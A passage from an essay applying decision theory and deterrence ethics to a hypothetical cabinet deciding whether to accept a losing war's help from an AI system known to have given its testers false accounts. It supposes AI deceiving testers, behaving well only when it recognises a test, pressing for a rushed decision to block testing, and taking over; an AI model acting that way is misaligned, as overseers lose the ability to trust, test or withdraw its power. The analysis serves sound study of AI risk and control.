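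The chance of recovery affects the limit more than most of the other assumptions do. In the first five rows of the table, lowering that chance from 80 percent to 10 percent multiplies the limit by between 1.7 and 5. A minister arguing for or against accepting should probably spend more time on whether the neighbour's rule would last than on whether AI takeover should score 0 or 20.

### Counting permanence twice

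The minister's scores already include permanence. A defeat that is later undone gets 70 and a permanent defeat gets 10, and the 60-point gap exists because the second defeat never ends. AI takeover gets 0 partly for the same reason. An additional penalty for the takeover's irreversibility would count permanence twice.

Suppose the minister takes another 30 points off AI takeover because it is irreversible, giving it a score of −30. When the chance of recovery is 10 percent, the highest acceptable probability of misalignment falls from 61 to about 45 percent. But permanent defeat is irreversible too, so the same rule would lower its score from 10 to −20. With both penalties, the limit is about 62 percent, close to the original 61. The first penalty lowered the limit almost entirely because it was applied to only one of the two permanent outcomes.

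A further penalty can be justified if there is a separate reason for it. Sunstein distinguishes irreversibility as lost option value from the idea that some losses are distinctive or even unique in kind. The end of human self-government everywhere might be such a loss, while the end of one country's self-government is terrible but has happened many times. A minister who thinks this can give AI takeover a lower score, but should say what the deduction is for and not make the same deduction again under another name.

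It is easy to make the same mistake with option value. The OECD chapter says that it "is not a component of total economic value" and treats it as a reminder to decide rationally, although analysts sometimes list it alongside the other benefits of preserving a forest. If the cabinet works out what it would do after each possible test result, its calculation already includes the value of keeping the choice open, and adding ten points for flexibility would count that value twice. Future generations' freedom to correct mistakes can be double-counted too. If that freedom is part of the reason a defeat that is later undone scores 70, it can't also be a separate reason to prefer that defeat to takeover.

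### What a test would be worth

So far the cabinet has had to accept or refuse at once. Suppose the chance of recovery is 80 percent, which makes the limit 28 percent, and the cabinet thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the system is misaligned. Accepting now is worth 0.7 × 91.6 = 64.1, slightly less than the 66.4 for refusing.

Now suppose the engineers offer a perfect test, and that the delay costs 5 points because the army loses ground in the meantime. There is a 70 percent chance that the system passes, in which case the cabinet accepts. Otherwise it refuses. Waiting is worth

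0.7 × 91.6 + 0.3 × 66.4 − 5 = 79.0.

Before subtracting any loss from delay, waiting is worth about 84.0. This is about 17.6 more than the better of the two immediate choices, and that difference is the option value. The cabinet should be willing to accept a loss up to that amount in exchange for a perfect test.

A useless test involves the same loss of 5 but gives the cabinet no information. The cabinet would still refuse, and waiting would be worth 66.4 − 5 = 61.4, the worst of the four results. Most real tests lie between these extremes. Suppose a trustworthy system always passes, but the test catches only half of misaligned systems. A pass then lowers the probability of misalignment from 30 to about 18 percent, which is low enough for the cabinet to accept the system. Waiting for this test is worth about 69.1.

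| Choice, with a 30% chance of misalignment and an 80% chance of recovery | Value |
|---|---|
| Accept now | 64.1 |
| Refuse | 66.4 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 79.0 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of misaligned systems | 69.1 |
| Wait for a useless test | 61.4 |

A test has to catch at least 37 percent of misaligned systems to be worth its cost of 5. Below about 11 percent, it isn't worth running even for free, because the cabinet would refuse whatever the result. Systems that recognise tests and behave well during them could easily push the catch rate that low. The engineers' most useful task may therefore be to measure how often their test catches systems they have deliberately trained to hide something.

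The 5-point penalty for waiting also depends on an assumption about what delay does. Delay may do no harm, or it may lose the cabinet the war. With an 80 percent chance of recovery, losing 5 points is equivalent to a 19 percent chance that the country falls before the perfect test is finished. If the chance of recovery is only 10 percent, falling during the test would be much worse, and the same 19 percent risk lowers the value of waiting by about 10 points. Waiting is then worth 58.1 and accepting at once is worth 58.2, so even a perfect test can take too long to be worth waiting for when defeat would probably be permanent.

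The system might also insist on an answer tonight. A trustworthy system could have an honest reason to hurry, since the front is collapsing, but a misaligned one would gain more from preventing the test. If the chance of recovery is 80 percent and the deadline is real, the cabinet must choose between 64.1 and 66.4, and it should refuse by a narrow margin.

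## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

The calculated limit of 28 percent helps the cabinet only if someone can say how likely the AI system is to be misaligned. Suppose one engineer puts the chance at 10 percent and another at 60. Both know about the false accounts, and no test they could finish before the capital falls would change either estimate much. The cabinet should accept the AI's help under the first estimate and refuse it under the second. The chance of recovering from defeat is hardly more certain, since it is based on thirteen recoveries in three upheavals, all of them before advanced AI.

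Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, suggests that the rational response to such a risk partly depends on how severe the uncertainty is. People may have numerical probabilities, know only which outcomes are more likely than others, or not know even that. The cabinet is probably in the second position. Its ministers may agree that defeat without the AI is more likely than an AI takeover with their help, and that a takeover would be worse than defeat, but on nothing more exact.

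### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka analysed nuclear deterrence as a choice of this kind. A superpower that keeps its nuclear weapons accepts a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, while one that disarms alone accepts a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by its rival. Kavka considered the choice from a utilitarian viewpoint, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, and he thought neither of two well-known rules handled it very plausibly.

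One of these rules is to maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, as the cabinet did in calculating its limit. Defensible estimates of these values and probabilities can favour either keeping the weapons or disarming. If nuclear war is three times as bad as domination, and keeping the weapons carries a 1 percent risk of war while disarming carries an 80 percent risk of domination, keeping them is clearly better. If war is a hundred times as bad and the risks are 10 and 40 percent, disarming is clearly better.

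The other rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it also ignores any that people do have. A patient who followed it would lose a leg rather than have an operation to save it, because anaesthetics occasionally kill. If only armed countries suffer nuclear war, maximin favours disarmament even if the risk of war is one in a billion. It gives the cabinet no answer if the neighbour might accept the AI's offer when the cabinet refuses it, because an AI takeover is then the worst outcome of both choices.

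Kavka proposed a different rule, the disaster avoidance principle. It tells people to choose the option that makes it least likely that any of the disasters will happen. He meant it for a restricted kind of case, with three main features:

1. The chooser has no reliable numbers for how likely the disasters are or how bad they would be.
2. The chooser can still confidently rank the disasters by likelihood and by badness.
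3. The disasters are all extremely bad, and roughly comparable in size.

He concluded that nuclear deterrence is permissible from the utilitarian viewpoint, because keeping the weapons gives the lower chance of disaster.

Kavka's rule depends most on the third condition. If the risk of domination from disarming is five times the risk of war from keeping the weapons, the rule agrees with expected utility as long as war is less than five times as bad as domination. A chooser can be fairly sure of that without knowing either risk or how bad either disaster would be. But if the disasters differ enormously in size, the rule leads to absurd choices, such as preferring a 10 percent risk of human extinction to an 11 percent risk of losing one city.

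This is also where Kavka's conclusion about deterrence is most open to attack. Soviet domination might be comparable to a war that killed a tenth of humanity, but not to extinction, at least for those who, like McMahan, count the future generations who would never live.

Another difficulty is that deterrence has to work every year. Hellman points out that if it had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war during an 85-year life. The probability is about 57 percent. If disarming carried an 80 percent risk of domination, the cumulative risk of nuclear war from keeping the weapons would exceed it after about 160 years. Rendall and colleagues think that nuclear deterrence is nearly certain to fail eventually. They also think that its success so far has made governments complacent, and expect apparent success in aligning AI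 to do the same.

### Whether the cabinet's two disasters are comparable

Kavka's rule seems to favour accepting the AI's help. In the opening hypothetical, refusing left a 70 percent chance of defeat, while accepting left at most a 30 percent chance of disaster (20 percent for defeat and 10 percent for takeover). The rule would favour accepting even if the risk of takeover were 40 percent.

That should make the cabinet suspicious because of the third condition. If the country has 30 million people and the occupation lasts forty years, 1.2 billion person-years pass without self-government. An AI takeover that affected 8 billion people for only a century would mean 800 billion, nearly 700 times as many, before counting anybody after that century. If a year under either ruler is about equally bad, the two disasters differ greatly in size and Kavka's rule doesn't apply, so the cabinet can't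 use it to decide either way.

A rough calculation can then do better than the rule. Accepting lowers the risk of defeat by 50 percentage points. If takeover is 700 times as bad as defeat, accepting is worth it only if it raises the risk of takeover by less than about 0.07 percentage points. No engineer could honestly promise so small an increase from a system that has already deceived its testers, so a minister who believes these premises can refuse without settling whether the chance of misalignment is 10 percent or 60. As Hellman says of nuclear war, even estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can be useful. The limit of 28 percent was far looser because the minister who calculated it scored AI takeover as only slightly worse than the permanent defeat of one country.

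Most of the gap comes from the number of people affected, rather than from permanence. If the neighbour held the country for the whole century, the loss would be 3 billion person-years, and takeover would still be more than 250 times as bad. A minister who counts only the country's own citizens would find takeover just two and a half times as bad as the forty-year occupation. The two disasters are then comparable, and Kavka's rule favours accepting. If the minister counts everybody, they become comparable mainly if the neighbour's victory would lead to permanent rule over the whole world.

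Counting person-years also assumes that a year under the AI would be as bad as a year of occupation, which depends on what the AI would do. If it left people comfortable but powerless, and each year were only a hundredth as bad, a century of takeover would be about seven times as bad as the occupation. If it killed everyone, the estimate of 700 times would be far too low.

### Murderous policies and dangerous ones

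Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher and former Catholic priest, rejected nuclear deterrence in *The Logic of Deterrence*. He argued that if an act is wrong in all circumstances, it is also wrong to intend it or even to keep it open as an option. He accepted that deterrence depends less on what leaders say they will do than on their power to do it. But a country has that power only if everyone in the chain of command is ready to massacre civilians when ordered to. Kenny thought that a murderous policy must be abandoned and that this is "an end of the matter", while a merely dangerous one has to be compared with the alternatives.

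In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka replied that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. In his example, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money in the morning, and it depends only on your intention, so you have an excellent reason to form the intention but none to drink the toxin once you have been paid. Kavka thought a threat of retaliation could be similar if it was very likely to prevent a terrible attack. He conceded that a rational and good person could form such an intention only by becoming less rational or less good.

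The cabinet can mostly stay out of this dispute, because accepting the AI's help does not involve intending a takeover. Under Kenny's division, the offer counts as dangerous, so ministers must compare it with the alternatives. But if the AI's campaign plans depend on massacring civilians in the neighbour's cities, Kenny would tell the cabinet to reject those plans whatever the odds.

Kenny also examined an argument for deterrence that resembles Kavka's. Suppose nuclear war is ten times as bad as communist domination, but disarmament makes domination almost certain while deterrence carries a 1 percent risk of war. The expected loss from deterrence is then about a tenth of that from disarmament. Kenny objected that this treats war as a natural event, like a storm, when it depends partly on what one's own government later decides.

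The risk of AI takeover likewise depends on whether ministers hand over more power when the front line weakens, and whether they withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. Kenny asked defenders of deterrence what they would do if it failed, and thought that those who would launch the missiles had murder in their hearts. The cabinet similarly needs to ask each of its members whether they would switch the system off if it began to act against orders, even if that meant losing the capital. If most of them would not, the cabinet shouldn't count on being able to withdraw the system's power.

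Another question is what the cabinet owes people in other countries, who would share the danger of a takeover but gain little from the cabinet's victory. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that anyone who makes a deterrent threat must be able to show the people it endangers that the policy benefits them on the whole. Kavka thought this was too strict, since quarantines can be justified even though they do not benefit the people they confine. He held that a practice can be justifiable if it benefits some people sufficiently more than it harms others. The cabinet's bargain has trouble meeting even this looser standard, because only one country would benefit and every country could suffer the losses.

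### Whether the choice is forced

Lesser-evil reasoning justifies a harmful choice only if every alternative is worse. Kavka accepted a version of this requirement, since he thought his argument about intentions applied to nuclear deterrence only if deterrence was necessary for defence. Hook had called the choice between surrender and nuclear war false because deterrence could avoid both. The cabinet is more constrained, but it still has more than two options.

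The cabinet could negotiate its defeat. The neighbour expects to win but would lose soldiers and money in the last six months of fighting, so the cabinet can offer to surrender early in exchange for concessions. It should seek the ones that make recovery more likely. The Baltic states benefited in 1991 from having formally kept their borders and parliaments, so a separate legal status may help later generations more than another strip of territory would. Locally recruited police, schools in the national language and limits on settlement would help too. For a minority in danger of extermination, safe passage abroad before the surrender matters more than any of these.

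The neighbour could break all of these promises, but people already abroad would be safe, and foreign observers could at least expose any breach. The cabinet has less bargaining power after each town it loses, so it can't keep this option as a last resort.

Delay can be worthwhile for reasons other than testing the AI. For example, a foreign power might decide to send weapons, or winter might slow the rival's advance.

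Limited help is often the best candidate. The cabinet could take advice and withhold the data centre, or use a weaker AI system that its engineers understand better. But a half-measure can backfire, as Kavka argued about milder forms of nuclear deterrence. A promise to strike only military targets far from cities might deter the enemy less reliably, which could make war more likely and increase the danger to the civilians it was meant to spare. Similarly, if limited help fails to hold the front, ministers may accept the full offer in a panic three months later, with no time to test anything. A cabinet that chooses limited help should decide beforehand what it will do if that help is not enough.

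Finally, the cabinet could approach the neighbour about the AI. Neither government gains if the cabinet loses control of a system that then threatens both. The cabinet could hand over the engineers' evidence of deception and propose that neither side give the system computing power or command of weapons. The neighbour has good reason to agree, since it is winning without the AI. For the same reason, it may offer little in return, and the cabinet might stop the danger from the AI and still lose the war. Each side would also need to check that the other was complying, probably by inspecting data centres during the war.

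### The peacetime version of the choice

The United States has far more options than the cabinet had, yet some of its officials and technology executives describe its choice similarly, as racing to superintelligence or losing to China. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in racing: the United States might lose, since at most one country can win; the race might lead to war; and humanity might lose control of the AI.

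They argue that war is a danger partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Spies can count missiles, but estimates of what an AI system can do are often wrong, so two governments could each believe that they would win. Either might also fear that the other was about to pull far ahead, and states have started preventive wars for that reason. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war over AI would happen soon, because politicians tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think one becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself at great speed. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

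A race makes a loss of control more likely by taking time and money from safety research, encouraging secrecy and tempting developers to loosen restraints. The least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns.

Whether the United States is forced to race depends on what China is doing. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, which would be odd if it believed it was in such a race. A secret Chinese programme could look much the same from outside, so this is fairly weak evidence. But if they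 are right, an American decision to race could lead China to start racing too.

Precautions may also cost much less than people fear. In the 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power for AI as China, which he considered worth a lead of one to two years. The safety bills then under discussion mainly required large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and protect whistleblowers. He put the direct cost of testing at about a thousandth of the cost of training a leading model. With staff time and delay included, people at AI companies suggested a figure of 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for later demands such as outside audits. The combined 2 percent would reduce the American advantage from 10 times to about 9.8.

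If the lead in time grows with the logarithm of the advantage in computing power, that reduction shortens the lead by three to six days. By contrast, Alexander cited a projection that selling advanced chips to China would cut the advantage to about twofold. He added that safety rules might even help the United States stay ahead, because the security that keeps an AI in a data centre also keeps spies out.

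His figures are rough, and some come from private conversations. They also cover only modest rules, so they do not show that one country could pause for a long time and lose little of its lead. But they undermine the claim that the United States must choose between safety and its lead, at least for precautions of this size.

More ambitious measures need China's agreement. Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI development could hold forever, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence with ordinary hardware. They have more hope for joint safety research, and suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums as a first step. Even without an agreement, one country can share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.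 A government that found a reliable way to align AI would have a similar reason to share it with its rivals.

### Four errors to check for

The cabinet has to reason about all this while losing a war, and some mistakes are easy to make under that pressure.

| Error | How to recognise it | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every defeat permanent | Ministers describe the neighbour's cruelty but cannot say what would keep its rule from weakening | Accepting too readily |
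| Treating any AI help as total surrender of control | Ministers object to a set of maps in the same words as to the data centre | Refusing useful help, or giving away everything after the first step |
| Letting "temporary" powers persist | The order has no end date, or nobody is training the people who would take over | Accepting too readily, then failing to withdraw |
| Ignoring who bears the cost of defeat | The people arguing most calmly for surrender have somewhere else to live | Refusing too readily |

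The second error can lead to opposite decisions. A minister who thinks all help is equally dangerous will refuse the maps. If the cabinet overrules that minister and takes the maps, the same belief implies that withholding the factories would no longer protect anything.

Temporary powers are hard to end because the government that holds them also decides whether the emergency is over. Egypt declared a state of emergency after the assassination of President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and kept it in force until 2012. A cabinet that wants to give an AI power only temporarily can make the power lapse unless ministers renew it, and require a larger majority for each renewal. This works only if someone other than the AI can cut it off on the day the power lapses.

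Defeat harms some people much more than others. A minority that the neighbour has threatened to exterminate may lose everything, while a shopkeeper in the capital may mainly notice new banknotes and a curfew. Leaders also face unusual dangers, such as prison or execution, which may be why they describe defeat as the end of the nation. In his book on deterrence, Kenny asked whether Poles in the worst days of martial law had wanted the West to end their suffering with a nuclear bomb on Warsaw. The cabinet could ask refugees from the occupied districts, who know more about the occupation than any minister does, whether they would want this system to have the data centre, knowing that it has lied to its testers. Their answer may be less obvious than the one Kenny expected.

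### Questions for the decision-maker

The order matters, because an early answer may make the later questions unnecessary.

1. Is there any option that avoids both disasters, or makes both much less likely? If there is, take it.
2. What exactly would the AI get, and could people take it back next month without losing the war?
3. What does the rival want from the defeated, and what would stop its rule from weakening as past conquerors' rule did?
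4. If the offer is refused here, who else is likely to accept it?
5. Who would suffer under each outcome, and which of them has had any say?
6. Is a takeover about as bad as this defeat, ten times worse or hundreds of times worse? Is that ratio larger than the ratio between the reduction in the risk of defeat and the added risk of takeover?
7. What event would make the government withdraw the AI's power, who would give the order, and would that person give it with enemy troops outside the capital?
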